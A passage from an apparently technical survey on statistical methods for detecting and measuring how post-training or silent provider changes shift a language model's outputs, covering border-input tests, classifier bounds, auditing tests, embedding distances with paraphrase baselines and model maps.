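If a token's logit changes by a small amount δ, the squared signal-to-noise ratio of one draw at temperature T is about p(1 − p)(δ/T)², where p is the token's probability. For two tied tokens, p(1 − p) is 0.25, so with δ = 0.01 the ratio is 0.000025 at T = 1 and 0.25 at T = 0.01. The number of draws needed to detect the change is inversely proportional to this ratio, so sampling at T = 0.01 requires about one ten-thousandth as many draws. Chauvin and colleagues prove that as T approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit if the top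 tokens are exactly tied and falls to zero if a single token has the highest logit.

Exact ties should almost never occur, because logits can take so many values. In practice, rounding makes some logits equal, and small random variations in the server's arithmetic can put either of two close tokens first. A service asked for T = 0 may therefore return different first tokens on different occasions, and this makes border inputs visible in the text alone. The search has three steps:

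1. Send a large number of very short prompts, three times each, at T = 0 or the lowest temperature allowed.
2. Keep the prompts that gave more than one first token.
3. Sample each kept prompt 50 times to record its normal frequencies.

If the service returns each of two tied tokens half the time, three requests reveal both with probability 0.75. To check later for a change, the measurer sends five border inputs three times each, computes the total variation distance between the new and recorded frequencies for each input, and averages the results.

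Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on nine models in TinyChange, the benchmark of slightly altered models described above. With hourly checks costing $2.20 a year, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90. Model Equality Testing, run at T = 0, reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT's AUC for detecting a single step of fine-tuning was 0.87. Its overall results came close to those of logprob tracking, which needs top-k lists.

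Border inputs were common in commercial services. The researchers searched 131 low-cost endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers. They found at least one border input on 73% of the endpoints with 1,000 candidate prompts each, and on 76% with 2,000. The figure was 78% when they included endpoints that responded only with reasoning switched on. Border inputs seem to be specific to a model. A border input found at one provider was more likely to work for the same model at another provider, but it barely helped in finding border inputs for other models.

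Daily monitoring of an earlier, smaller set of 53 endpoints over 23 days found lasting changes at 8. Together AI's changelog confirms one of them, a redirect of requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer model with 14 billion parameters. B3IT requires control of the temperature, so it can't run as designed on models that don't let the user set it, such as GPT-6 Astra. It also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was not visible.

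B3IT's total variation does not measure the distance between two models. In the example with tied tokens, an update of 0.01 produces a total variation of 0.5 at very low temperature but 0.0025 at T = 1, as in ordinary use. A large update could even leave a border input's frequencies unchanged if it moved both tied logits equally.

In a study of post-training, B3IT is most useful for checking whether a hosted model changed during sampling. If sampling takes several days, researchers can test the model's border inputs before and after, and discard the data if the test detects a change.

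### Classifiers as measuring tools

A third approach is to train a classifier to predict which model produced a response, then measure its accuracy on responses not used in training. Half the responses should come from each model, because with nine base responses for every tuned one, a classifier could be 90% accurate by always predicting "base".

Accuracy on balanced data gives a lower bound on total variation. Let A be the set of texts that the classifier labels "tuned". It is right about a tuned response with probability Q(A) and about a base response with probability 1 − P(A), so its accuracy is

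a = ½Q(A) + ½[1 − P(A)] = ½ + ½[Q(A) − P(A)].

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of responses, so Q(A) − P(A) can't exceed it. Therefore

total variation ≥ 2a − 1.

An accuracy of 85% implies a total variation of at least 0.70, but the measured accuracy has sampling error. With 1,000 independent held-out responses, the 95% interval runs from about 83% to 87%, which supports a total variation of at least about 0.66. All responses to a prompt should also be on the same side of the split between training and held-out data, so that the classifier can't succeed by memorising answers to particular prompts.

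The bound applies to the responses pooled across all prompts. If both models received the same prompts, it also applies to the average total variation per prompt, because pooling can't raise the total variation above that average. If the models received different prompts, the classifier may learn to tell the topics apart instead of the models.

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a text-embedding model to identify which of various language models wrote a response, using 10,000 responses from each for training and 1,000 for testing. Given a single response from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3, the classifier identified the source 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In two-way comparisons among these five, the lowest accuracy was 97.2%, which implies a total variation distance of at least about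 0.94 between the outputs of any two.

For Qwen2.5-7B and its tuned version, the accuracy was 96.8%, which would put the distance from base to tuned at 0.94 or more. However, in the rest of the study, base models continued web documents at T = 0.6 with a repetition penalty, while tuned models answered chat prompts with greedy decoding. Sun and colleagues describe no separate procedure for the Qwen pair. If they used the same procedure for it, the classifier could have relied partly on differences in prompts and settings.

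Two of their fine-tuning experiments give cleaner evidence about post-training. In the first, they fine-tuned one copy of the Qwen2.5-7B base model on responses written by Llama 3.1 8B and another on responses written by Gemma 2 9B. The classifier distinguished the two resulting models with 98.9% accuracy, so the total variation distance between their outputs was at least about 0.98. By the triangle inequality, at least one model's outputs must have been 0.49 or more from the base model's under the same prompts and settings. In the second experiment, they fine-tuned the Llama and Gemma base models on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues, and the classifier's accuracy at telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. Training examples can therefore separate models with a common base or bring models from different families closer together.

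### What survives when the text is rewritten

High accuracy does not show what the classifier relied on, so Sun and colleagues altered the responses, trained a new classifier on the altered texts and measured how far accuracy fell. Another language model did the paraphrasing, translating and summarising. The table gives accuracies as percentages.

| Text given to the classifier | Five chat services | Four tuned open-weight models | Four base models |
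|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1 | 96.3 | 87.3 |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1 | 93.8 | 75.4 |
| Words only, in random order | 88.9 | 88.9 | 68.3 |
| Letters in random order | 39.1 | 38.6 | 38.9 |
| Formatting marks only | 73.1 | 77.7 | 38.5 |
| Paraphrase | 91.4 | 92.2 | 71.7 |
| Chinese translation | 91.8 | 92.7 | 74.0 |
| Summary | 58.1 | 57.5 | 44.7 |
| Guessing | 20 | 25 | 25 |

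Word choice alone is enough to identify most responses, since shuffling the words lowers accuracy on the tuned models by only a few points. But wording can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy stays above 90% after translation into Chinese. The models probably also differ in what they include and how they arrange it. Formatting identifies tuned models fairly well and base models poorly, perhaps because base models mostly write plain text.

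Paraphrasing both models' responses with the same procedure can't increase the total variation between them, so a classifier's accuracy on the paraphrases also gives a valid lower bound for the original texts. If a classifier correctly identified the source of 95% of the original responses and 80% of the paraphrases, the total variation would be at least 0.90 for the originals and at least 0.60 for the paraphrases. The second figure is more useful to a reader who cares about content.

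### Where classifier accuracy misleads

Two distributions can be very different even when a classifier trained to tell them apart has an accuracy near 50%. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish responses that one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, wrote under different sampling methods. The highest accuracy was 59.6%, for greedy decoding against ordinary sampling. That accuracy implies a total variation distance of at least 0.19, but the true distance for each prompt is probably close to 1, because greedy decoding always gives the same response and ordinary sampling will rarely reproduce a long response word for word.

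The classifier missed this because it classified one response at a time. A single greedy response looks much like a sampled one, and the difference appears only when the same prompt is repeated. The MMD compares repeated responses to a prompt, which helps explain why Gao and colleagues found differences in temperature easy to detect. If post-training mainly makes a model repeat its most common answers, a classifier that takes single responses may detect little change. A classifier given several responses to the same prompt together could detect the repetition, but the bound would then apply to groups of responses rather than single ones.

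Accuracies near 100% are also hard to compare. Once a classifier is 99% accurate, the bound is already 0.98, and a second tuned model that had moved much further from the base could raise it by only 0.02. Sun and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of tokens the classifier could read and levelled off at about 256. Shorter excerpts keep accuracy further from 100%, so they can be better for ranking several tuned models by their distance from one base, as long as every comparison uses the same length.

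### Tests on a chosen behaviour

Evaluators often want to know only whether a model's outputs have changed in one particular way. A company that fine-tunes a support assistant, for example, expects its wording to change and may only want to know whether it has become ruder. A general test would reject the null hypothesis because of the new wording, without showing whether rudeness had increased. The company can measure that directly by scoring responses from before and after fine-tuning for rudeness and comparing the scores.

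Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, developed a test of this kind with a tolerance, ε. A scoring program gives each response a number from 0 to 1, and the test asks whether the two models' distributions of scores differ by more than ε. It works like a series of bets against the claim that they don't:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
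2. Send the next prompt to both models and score the two responses, b for the original model and b′ for the new one.
3. Apply a function φ to both scores. This function is a small neural network, trained on the earlier scores to give higher values to scores typical of the original model.
4. Multiply the wealth by [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)]/e^ε.
5. Report a change if the wealth reaches 20. Otherwise retrain φ with the new scores included and go back to step 2.

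If the true difference is within the tolerance, the expected multiplier is at most 1, so no betting strategy increases the wealth on average. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, so the false alarm rate is at most 5%. This holds however often the measurer checks the results, so the test can stop as soon as the wealth reaches 20. Repeating an ordinary 5% test after every batch would produce many more false alarms.

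Suppose the bracket in step 4 is 1.05 for every prompt. The wealth passes 20 after 62 prompts with no tolerance, and after 67 with ε = 0.0038. With ε = 0.076, each multiplier is below 1, so the wealth shrinks and the test never reports a change. ε limits the largest difference in the average of φ between the two models, over all the functions the network can represent. This distance has no everyday meaning, so the measurer needs to set ε by comparison with a familiar difference.

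Richter and colleagues gave models prompts that tend to provoke offensive text and scored the outputs with a commercial toxicity program. With the test's tolerance set to zero, they tested models whose safety training they had removed by fine-tuning. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples. When they compared a model with itself, false alarms stayed below 5%.

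They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct separately on five groups of tasks unrelated to safety. They set the lower end of the tolerance at 0.0038, the distance between the original model and the same model with different sampling settings, and the upper end at 0.076, the distance between the original and a version trained to refuse less. At low tolerances the test flagged all five models every time, but it stopped flagging each model as the tolerance approached that model's estimated distance. One of the five, whose training included describing code and detecting stereotypes, had the highest toxicity score of all the models, including the version trained to refuse less.

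For translation, Richter and colleagues set the tolerance to the distance between Llama 3's outputs before and after adding examples to the prompt. The examples raised its average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, from 0.168 to 0.177. They then compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that scored 0.297. The test detected a difference larger than the tolerance in nearly every run after only 100 samples.

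A tolerance ε suits comparisons of base and tuned models, which are already known to differ. Rejection is evidence that the difference exceeds ε, but failure to reject may mean that the measurer stopped too early. The result can also be no better than the scoring program, and Richter and colleagues note that nobody has a reliable scorer for behaviours such as deception. They add that their test is not designed to find isolated changes, such as a behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger.

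### Tests on linguistic features

When no single behaviour stands out in advance, the measurer can test a list of simple features. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had language models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, including 2,000 reviews from each of five OpenAI completion models. They scored each text for sentiment, variety of vocabulary and several psychological categories based on word lists, including one that uses pronouns to estimate the writer's social standing relative to the audience. They report that such features can distinguish between language models without costly benchmarks.

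The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can compare two models on one feature at a time, such as response length. Its statistic is the largest gap, across all thresholds, between the shares of each model's texts that fall below the threshold. If 70% of a base model's responses have fewer than 200 words and only 30% of the tuned model's do, the statistic is at least 0.4. Apart from sampling error, it is also a lower bound on total variation, because "fewer than 200 words" defines a set of responses just as a classifier's label does. This bound is usually weaker than the one from a trained classifier, but the feature and threshold describe what changed in plain terms.

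Testing many features raises the chance of a false alarm, and Dima and colleagues describe two remedies. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 20 features and a level of 0.05, each feature needs a p-value below 0.0025. Fisher's method combines several p-values into one by adding their logarithms. Two features with p-values of 0.06 and 0.08, neither significant alone, give a combined p-value of 0.03. Fisher's method assumes the tests are independent, but features of the same text are often related. For instance, longer reviews may score differently on vocabulary because of their length. A permutation test avoids that assumption by repeatedly shuffling the model labels and recording the largest gap across all features each time.

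A narrow test also gives a result in useful units. Suppose a tuned model refuses 24 of 200 requests and its base model refuses 4 of 200. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 15 if the requests are independent. A user can judge whether that difference matters, but can't do the same with an MMD of 0.03. A general test is better when the measurer doesn't know what might have changed, or suspects that a provider has replaced the model. To combine the two, the measurer can divide the prompts in half, use a classifier or a list of features on the first half to find what differs, and measure only those differences on the second.

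## Distance between responses in embedding space, judged against paraphrases

General two-sample tests are sensitive to every difference in wording, so they can show a large change between two models that give the same advice in different words. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy", which make the same recommendation although a model may give them different probabilities. Embeddings can reduce the effect of wording because texts with similar meanings should have nearby vectors.

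### From text to distance

An embedding model, or embedder, splits a text into tokens, computes a vector for each token based on its context, and combines these into one vector for the whole text, often by averaging them. The vectors typically contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. Developers usually train embedders on pairs of related texts, so that related texts get similar vectors and unrelated texts get different ones.

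Cosine distance compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v)/(|u||v|).

For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) both have length 1 and their dot product is 0.6, so the cosine distance is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The distance is 0 for vectors in the same direction, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite vectors. Values from different embedders aren't directly comparable, because one embedder might rarely place two English texts more than 0.3 apart, while another might often place them 0.8 apart.

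### Separating movement from spread

The obvious measure of change is B, the average distance between the base model's response and the tuned model's response to the same prompt. B depends both on how far the average response has moved and on how varied each model's responses are. It is above zero even for an unchanged model, because two independent responses to one prompt usually differ.

To separate them, the measurer also needs each model's within-model spread, W, the average distance between two independent responses to the prompt. The Olmo 3 study used the same kind of average to measure diversity. Scale every vector to length 1, and let μ_P and μ_Q be the average vectors of the base and tuned models. For independent vectors, the average dot product is the dot product of the averages, so

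B = 1 − μ_P · μ_Q, W_P = 1 − |μ_P|², W_Q = 1 − |μ_Q|².

Embedding displacement is the distance between the two averages, |μ_P − μ_Q|. Expanding its square and substituting gives

|μ_P − μ_Q|² = |μ_P|² + |μ_Q|² − 2μ_P · μ_Q = 2B − W_P − W_Q.

Suppose the between-model distance is 0.30, the base model's spread is 0.32 and the tuned model's is 0.12. Squared displacement is 0.60 − 0.44 = 0.16, so the displacement is 0.40. Rearranging the formula shows that B is half the squared displacement, 0.08, plus the average of the two spreads, 0.22. Spread therefore accounts for 0.22 of the 0.30. With other spreads, the same between-model distance could mean no movement at all or much more:

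| Between-model distance | Base spread | Tuned spread | Squared displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Squared displacement is the maximum mean discrepancy with the dot product as its kernel, so the sample estimate should likewise leave out comparisons of a response with itself. Averaging each model's r response vectors and squaring the distance between the two averages overestimates squared displacement by (W_P + W_Q)/r on average. In the example, ten responses from each model would give 0.204 instead of 0.16, and one response from each would give 0.60, which is twice the between-model distance.

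Narrowing also causes some displacement, because the average of varied unit vectors is shorter than the average of similar ones. The average has length √(1 − W), which is 0.82 for the base model and 0.94 for the tuned model. If the two averages pointed in the same direction, this difference in length would give a squared displacement of 0.013, so most of the 0.16 comes from a change in direction.

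Total variation is at least half the displacement, here 0.20, because two unit vectors are at most 2 apart. But a small displacement does not imply a small total variation. If the base model's vectors point north half the time and south half the time, while the tuned model's are split equally between east and west, both averages are zero. The displacement is then zero even though the models have no responses in common.

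### Building a paraphrase reference

A displacement of 0.40 is hard to interpret without knowing how far ordinary rewording moves the average. The procedure below combines parts of published methods. Rauba and colleagues compare embedded responses statistically. *Characterizing how 'distributional' NLP corpora distance metrics are* (Ackerman, Kour and Farchi, 2023) uses paraphrase pairs to study distances between collections of text. *PTEB* (Frank and Afli, 2025) measures how rewording affects embedders. None of these three studies uses paraphrases as a scale for the distance between a base model's responses and those of its tuned version.

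1. Sample several responses per prompt from each model under matched settings, and compute the squared displacement for each prompt.
2. Have a language model reword every base response. The instructions should tell it to keep the claims, recommendations, degree of certainty, length and format.
3. Check that each rewording keeps the meaning, discard those that don't, and report how many failed. If a rewording fails, drop the original from the reference too, so that both sets cover the same responses.
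4. Embed the rewordings, and compute the squared displacement between the original base responses and their reworded versions. When averaging the distances between the two sets, leave out each response's distance to its own rewording, because that pair is unusually close.
5. Compare the base-to-tuned displacement with the base-to-reworded displacements, as a percentile or a ratio.

Suppose the base-to-reworded squared displacements across 100 prompts have a median of 0.02 and a 95th percentile of 0.05. A base-to-tuned value of 0.16 is above the 95th percentile and eight times the median. Without squaring, the tuned displacement is 0.40 and the median is 0.14, a ratio of 2.8, so a reported ratio should include its scale. Percentiles are easier to understand, but unlike ratios, they can't distinguish between values that are all above the highest paraphrase value.

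Step 4 compares sets of responses because the between-model distance should not be judged against single paraphrase distances. In the example, two independent base responses are 0.32 apart on average, but a response and its rewording might be only 0.10 apart. An unchanged model would therefore be about three times the paraphrase distance from the base model, and would appear to have moved far beyond rewording.

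A result below the paraphrase range shows that, in that embedder's space, post-training moved the average response less than rewording did. A result within the range could reflect a change in wording alone, or a change in meaning that barely affects the embedding. A result above the range is evidence that ordinary rewording does not explain the change. The cause could still be length, format or refusals, so evaluators have to rule these out before concluding that the models give different advice.

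### Paraphrases written by people

A language model's paraphrases reflect its own tendencies, so paraphrase pairs that people wrote independently are a useful second reference. Ackerman and colleagues used 404,290 pairs of questions from Quora, of which human annotators had marked 149,263 as paraphrases. They embedded the questions and treated the two sides of the paraphrase pairs as two collections with nearly the same meaning.

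Their annotated pairs show how loose the label "paraphrase" can be. In one pair, one question asks for the best book ever made and the other for the most important book the reader has read. These questions could easily have different answers, so including such pairs would widen the reference range of distances and make real changes in meaning look ordinary. The questions are also much shorter than most model responses, so the distances between them may not carry over to full answers.

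Ackerman and colleagues also asked which distances between collections reflect the whole distribution. Some measures rely on each text's nearest neighbour in the other collection, and can be low even if the two distributions are far apart. In post-training, this would happen if every tuned response closely resembled some base response, but the tuned model gave only a few of the base model's many answers. The paper proposes the energy distance as a representative measure that does reflect the whole distribution. With cosine distance, it has the same form as squared displacement, which is twice the between-model distance minus the two spreads.

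### How well paraphrasers preserve meaning

Frank and Afli compared three open-weight models as paraphrasers, using sentence pairs from standard tests of text similarity. A language model rated how well each paraphrase kept the meaning, from 0 to 5. Edit distance is the number of word changes divided by the length of the longer text.

| Paraphraser | Meaning kept (0–5) | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
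| Gemma 3 27B | 4.26 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.39 | 0.63 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.44 | 0.55 |

The paraphraser that changed the most words kept the meaning least well, although the ratings differ only slightly. Using a paraphraser that changes fewer words would narrow the reference and make the effect of post-training look larger, while using one that changes more words would widen the reference, but partly by changing the meaning.

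The ratings also depend on the judge. Four judges gave Gemma's rewordings average ratings from 4.22 to 4.68, a wider range than that between the three paraphrasers. Frank and Afli tested their judges against human similarity ratings. The average rank correlation was at least 0.8 for texts under ten words but 0.64 for texts of 20 words or more, and it fell to 0.32 on long sentences in one dataset. Most chatbot answers are longer than 20 words, so a measurer should have people check a sample of the rewordings instead of relying on a judge model alone.

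General instructions to preserve meaning may not be enough to produce a faithful paraphrase. In *Mind the Language Gap*, Buscemi, Lothritz and colleagues (2025) used language models to reword templates for bias tests. Some rewordings switched from plural to singular despite instructions to keep the grammatical number, turning a question about "men" and "women" into one about "a men" and "a women". Having the model identify the number first, and then stating it in the rewording prompt, worked much better. Someone rewording medical advice could similarly list the recommended action, the dose and any warnings, and instruct the model to keep each one.

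### How much the embedder matters

Frank and Afli tested five embedders on the original sentence pairs and on reworded versions. They scored each embedder by the rank correlation, in percentage points, between its similarities and human ratings of the original pairs. Average scores were between 1.69 and 5.09 points lower on the reworded pairs, though a perfect embedder would score the same on faithful rewordings. On one dataset, the largest embedder's score fell by 14.2 points.

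Some of that fall may come from the paraphrasing, since the human ratings describe the original sentences and the rewordings didn't keep the meaning perfectly. The fall shows that wording affects embeddings even when the meaning is nearly constant, but it measures changes in ranking, not the distance between a text and its paraphrase. Larger embedders aren't necessarily less sensitive to wording. Among three sizes of Qwen3 embedder, the smallest one's score fell by 4.2 points and the two larger ones' by 5.5 and 5.0.

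Rauba and colleagues found that switching embedders can also change whether a difference is statistically significant. They asked a language model a medical question with and without an instruction to act as a particular character, then compared the embeddings of the two sets of responses. The table gives their effect sizes, and an asterisk marks p < 0.05.

| Embedder | Doctor | Nurse | Robot from the future | Comedian | Child |
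|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada-002 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.26* | 0.24 | 0.33* |
| Jasper | 0.07* | 0.03* | 0.04* | 0.36* | 0.48* |
| Stella | 0.07* | 0.03* | 0.04* | 0.31* | 0.41* |
| Kalm | 0.03* | 0.02* | 0.05* | 0.23* | 0.35* |

Acting as a doctor had no significant effect with OpenAI's ada-002, but it did with each of the other three embedders, even though their effect sizes were smaller. Acting as a child had the largest effect with all four. The robot's effect was larger than the comedian's with ada-002 but far smaller with the others. A study of post-training should therefore use at least three embedders from different developers and build a separate paraphrase reference for each. If a tuned model is above the paraphrase range with one embedder but within it with another, researchers shouldn't claim that the change is larger than rewording would produce.

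### Cases where the scale misleads

One extra word can reverse a recommendation. "These tablets are safe with alcohol" and "These tablets are not safe with alcohol" share a subject and nearly all their words, so an embedder may place them close together. Suppose it puts them 0.03 apart, but puts the first sentence 0.15 from the faithful rewording "You can drink while taking this medication". The reversal would then be near the bottom of the paraphrase range, although it is the change that matters most to a patient. Such an embedder would violate Rauba and colleagues' assumption that pairs of texts which people judge equally similar are equally far apart in the embedding space.

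A positive control can show, before the study begins, whether the embedder detects reversed recommendations. The measurer takes, say, 50 base responses, reverses the recommendation in each with as few edits as possible, and computes the distance between each edited response and its original. If these distances are no larger than the paraphrase distances, the embedder can't distinguish reversals from paraphrases, and the measurer should instead extract the recommendation from each response and compare how often each model gives each recommendation.

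Refusals have the opposite effect. Suppose the tuned model refuses a prompt 30% of the time and otherwise answers exactly as the base model does, while the base model never refuses. If the average refusal is 0.9 from the average base response, displacement is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and its square is 0.073. This is above the paraphrase range in the earlier example, which correctly shows a change beyond rewording, but a reader might wrongly conclude that the answers themselves had changed. The measurer should report the refusal rate separately and recompute the displacement without refusals, which here would give zero.

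Length and format can also move an embedding without changing the advice. If a base model answers a question and then continues with unrelated text, the extra text moves its embedding away from that of a tuned model that gives the same answer and stops. Cutting both models' responses to the same number of words reduces this effect, but may remove a recommendation that comes at the end. Comparing results at two or three lengths shows whether the cutoff affects the result. Keeping only responses of similar length is riskier, because it may select unusually short base responses and unusually long tuned ones. To measure the effect of format, the measurer can remove headings and bullet marks from both sets of responses and check how much the displacement falls.

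The paraphraser's own style is harder to remove. Most paraphrasers are tuned models, so rewording a base response may make it sound more like an assistant. The reference would then include part of the change that the study is trying to measure, and post-training would look smaller than it is. The measurer can check this by comparing directions. Let s be the vector from the average base response to the average rewording, and t the vector from the average base response to the average tuned response. The share of the base-to-tuned path that rewording covers is

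(s · t)/|t|².

If s has length 0.14, t has length 0.40, and the cosine between them is 0.9, the share is 0.14 × 0.9/0.40, or about 32%. If rewording moved responses in an unrelated direction, the share would be near zero.

Using several paraphrasers from different families helps only if their styles differ. Another check is to reword both models' responses with the same paraphraser. If squared displacement falls from 0.16 to 0.06, wording or format probably caused much of the original difference. If it stays near 0.16, the difference survived rewording, as most of the classifier's accuracy did in the experiments on identifying models from paraphrased text. The displacement after rewording can exceed the original, because rewording can move the two averages further apart even though it can't increase total variation.

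### Distribution-based perturbation analysis

The paraphrase reference gives a scale but not a p-value. Rauba and colleagues' method, distribution-based perturbation analysis, tests whether two sets of embedded responses differ by more than chance. They developed it mainly for changes to a prompt, but it works in the same way for a change of model:

1. Sample k responses from each of the two models.
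2. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of base responses, and of every pair with one response from each model.
3. Measure how much the two collections of similarities differ. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence for this and call the result the effect size, ω.
4. Get a p-value for ω from a permutation test that shuffles the responses between the two models.

The shuffling has to apply to responses, not similarities, because the similarities aren't independent. Twenty responses per model give 190 within-base similarities and 400 between-model ones, but all 590 come from only 40 responses, and one odd response affects every pair it belongs to. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024) describes an earlier version of the method, which assumed that similarity scores were interchangeable. The 2025 version corrects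 this by shuffling the responses.

In the main experiment, the researchers expected medical roles to leave answers to a medical question roughly unchanged and other roles to change them. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the four medical roles had a significant effect, but five of the eight tests of other roles showed one. Smaller models didn't follow this pattern. Gemma 2 9B's answers changed significantly for three of the medical roles and none of the others.

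The effect sizes need their own baseline. GPT-4's results for medical roles ranged from 0.20 to 0.25 but were not significant, so a value of 0.2 is not evidence of a shift. Finite samples probably cause much of that value, as they do with plug-in estimates of total variation.

Rauba and colleagues also compared several models with GPT-4 on a fixed prompt. Only SmolLM and Llama 3.1 differed from it significantly. The other models may also differ from GPT-4 in ways the test missed, since it may have had too few samples and it detects only differences that show up in the similarity scores.

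One such blind spot matters for post-training. Suppose a base model gives answers A and B half the time each, and its tuned version always gives A. Two base responses agree half the time, and so do a base response and a tuned one. The two collections of similarities are therefore the same apart from sampling error, so ω is close to zero and the test can't detect the change. The method leaves out the similarities among tuned responses, which would reveal the change because tuned responses always agree. Squared displacement includes these similarities, and is 2 × 0.2 − 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 if A and B have a cosine distance of 0.4. It is therefore better to run the method in both directions, or to use squared displacement as the test statistic.

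Rauba and colleagues' comparison of statistics supports the same conclusion. Only two of the eight roles had a significant effect under the Jensen–Shannon divergence, while all eight did under the energy distance. The two measures therefore disagree on six roles, although the paper describes significance as fairly consistent across measures. The sizes of the energy distances are more informative than the p-values because they separate small effects from large ones, with 0.01 for each medical role and 0.14 for the child.

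Generating the responses usually takes most of the budget. At January 2025 prices, embedding 100 million tokens with OpenAI's models cost between $2 and $13.

### Placing many models on one map

A measurer with several tuned versions, a base model and perhaps a placebo can compare them all at once. The data kernel perspective space represents each model as a point, positioned according to its embedded responses. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, build it as follows:

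1. Send the same m prompts to each of n models and collect r responses to each prompt.
2. Embed the responses and average the r vectors for each prompt, so that each model has m average vectors.
3. For each pair of models, compute the displacement on every prompt, add up the squares, take the square root and divide by m.
4. Use multidimensional scaling, a method that finds a set of points whose distances match the computed ones as closely as possible.

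In one experiment, the researchers tried to predict how toxic the responses of 58 base, fine-tuned and merged models were. With enough prompts, they could predict a model's toxicity score better from the score of its nearest neighbor on the map, the model with the most similar responses, than from the average score of the models it was fine-tuned or merged from or into.

The map depends heavily on the prompts. Helm and colleagues fine-tuned 50 copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat on questions and answers from Yahoo. The training data for half the copies included some material on politics and government, and a classifier predicted which ones from each copy's position on the map. Ten prompts about politics worked about as well as 50 on topics that none of the copies had been fine-tuned on. With enough of these unrelated prompts, the classifier did better than chance.

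Helm and colleagues drew one response per prompt, which saves money but makes the distances include spread again. With r = 1, the average squared distance on a prompt is twice the between-model distance, so the earlier example would give 0.60 instead of 0.16. Using more prompts makes this figure more precise but doesn't remove the 0.44 that comes from spread. Spread adds about the same amount to every pair if all the models have similar spreads, but base and tuned models often don't, so the measurer should draw several responses per prompt or subtract the contribution of spread.

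Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues (2024) proved in *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* that, for a fixed set of models and prompts, the estimated map approaches the true one as r, the number of responses to each prompt, increases. If the number of prompts or models also grows, the average variance of the embedded responses, divided by r, must approach zero for the result to hold.

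Dividing by m in step 3 weakens the result when the prompt set grows. If two models have a displacement of 0.40 on every prompt, the formula gives 0.04 with 100 prompts and 0.004 with 10,000. Because embeddings have bounded length, every distance shrinks towards zero as prompts are added, so convergence alone doesn't show that the map preserves the differences between models. Dividing by √m gives 0.40 in both cases, and the same condition on the variance is still sufficient. With a fixed set of prompts, the choice of divisor only changes the map's scale.

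To test the theory, the researchers created up to 50 "models" by putting different sentences about the statistician R. A. Fisher in front of prompts to one Llama 3 8B chat model. They used up to 174 questions and 50 responses to each. The true map was unknown, so they compared maps from smaller samples with the map from all the data. Estimates improved with more questions and more responses. For the same total number of responses, adding questions seemed to help more than adding responses per question. The experiment shows that the estimates stabilize as the data grows, but it doesn't test models with different weights.

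Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues (2026), in *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models*, divide by √m and derive a bound on the error for finite samples. It depends mainly on

n/√(mr),

so with a fixed set of prompts, the number of responses per prompt should grow faster than the square of the number of models. Keeping this ratio constant while doubling the number of models requires four times as many responses from each, or eight times as many in total. A second term in the bound is proportional to 1/r, and adding prompts does not reduce it. The conditions are sufficient for accurate estimates, but fewer responses may be enough in practice.

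The researchers tested the bound with Gemma 2 2B, using two questions and, for n models, n^2.75 responses from each model to each question. Eight models required 304 responses per model to each question, or 4,864 in total. Twenty models required about 150,000 in total, which the researchers drew with replacement from a smaller pool. The error was below the bound in every reported case. However, a measurer can't calculate the necessary sample size from the formula alone, because the theorem doesn't give a value for one of the constants in the bound. The paper's simulations set it to 0.0005.

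If every point is within a distance κ of its true position, two models whose points are more than 2κ apart must differ. For a single base model and its tuned version, it is simpler to compute the displacement directly, because its error doesn't depend on how many other models are on the map. The map is more useful for seeing which of several tuned versions stayed closest to the base, or whether they all moved in the same direction. A two-dimensional picture can distort these distances, so comparisons should use the original values.

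## Entropy and diversity findings on base and tuned models, and why they disagree

Most researchers who compare base and tuned models find that post-training makes responses less varied, but a few find no difference, and variety increases by some measures. The results conflict mainly because researchers measure different things. One may measure the spread of the next-token distribution, another the variety of words and another the variety of final answers, and post-training can reduce one without reducing the others.

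### The mode-collapse dispute

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), an early Conjecture post on output diversity by the pseudonymous researcher janus, described prompts to which OpenAI's tuned model text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same completion every time. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the model strongly favoured 97. The post contrasted this with an older model, davinci, and blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a model fitted to people's preferences.

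Janus then learned from several sources that OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated samples rather than using RLHF. This ruled out RLHF as the cause of the behavior Janus had observed, but the observations themselves were still valid. Samples can show that two models behave differently, but identifying which training method caused the difference requires knowing how the developer trained them.

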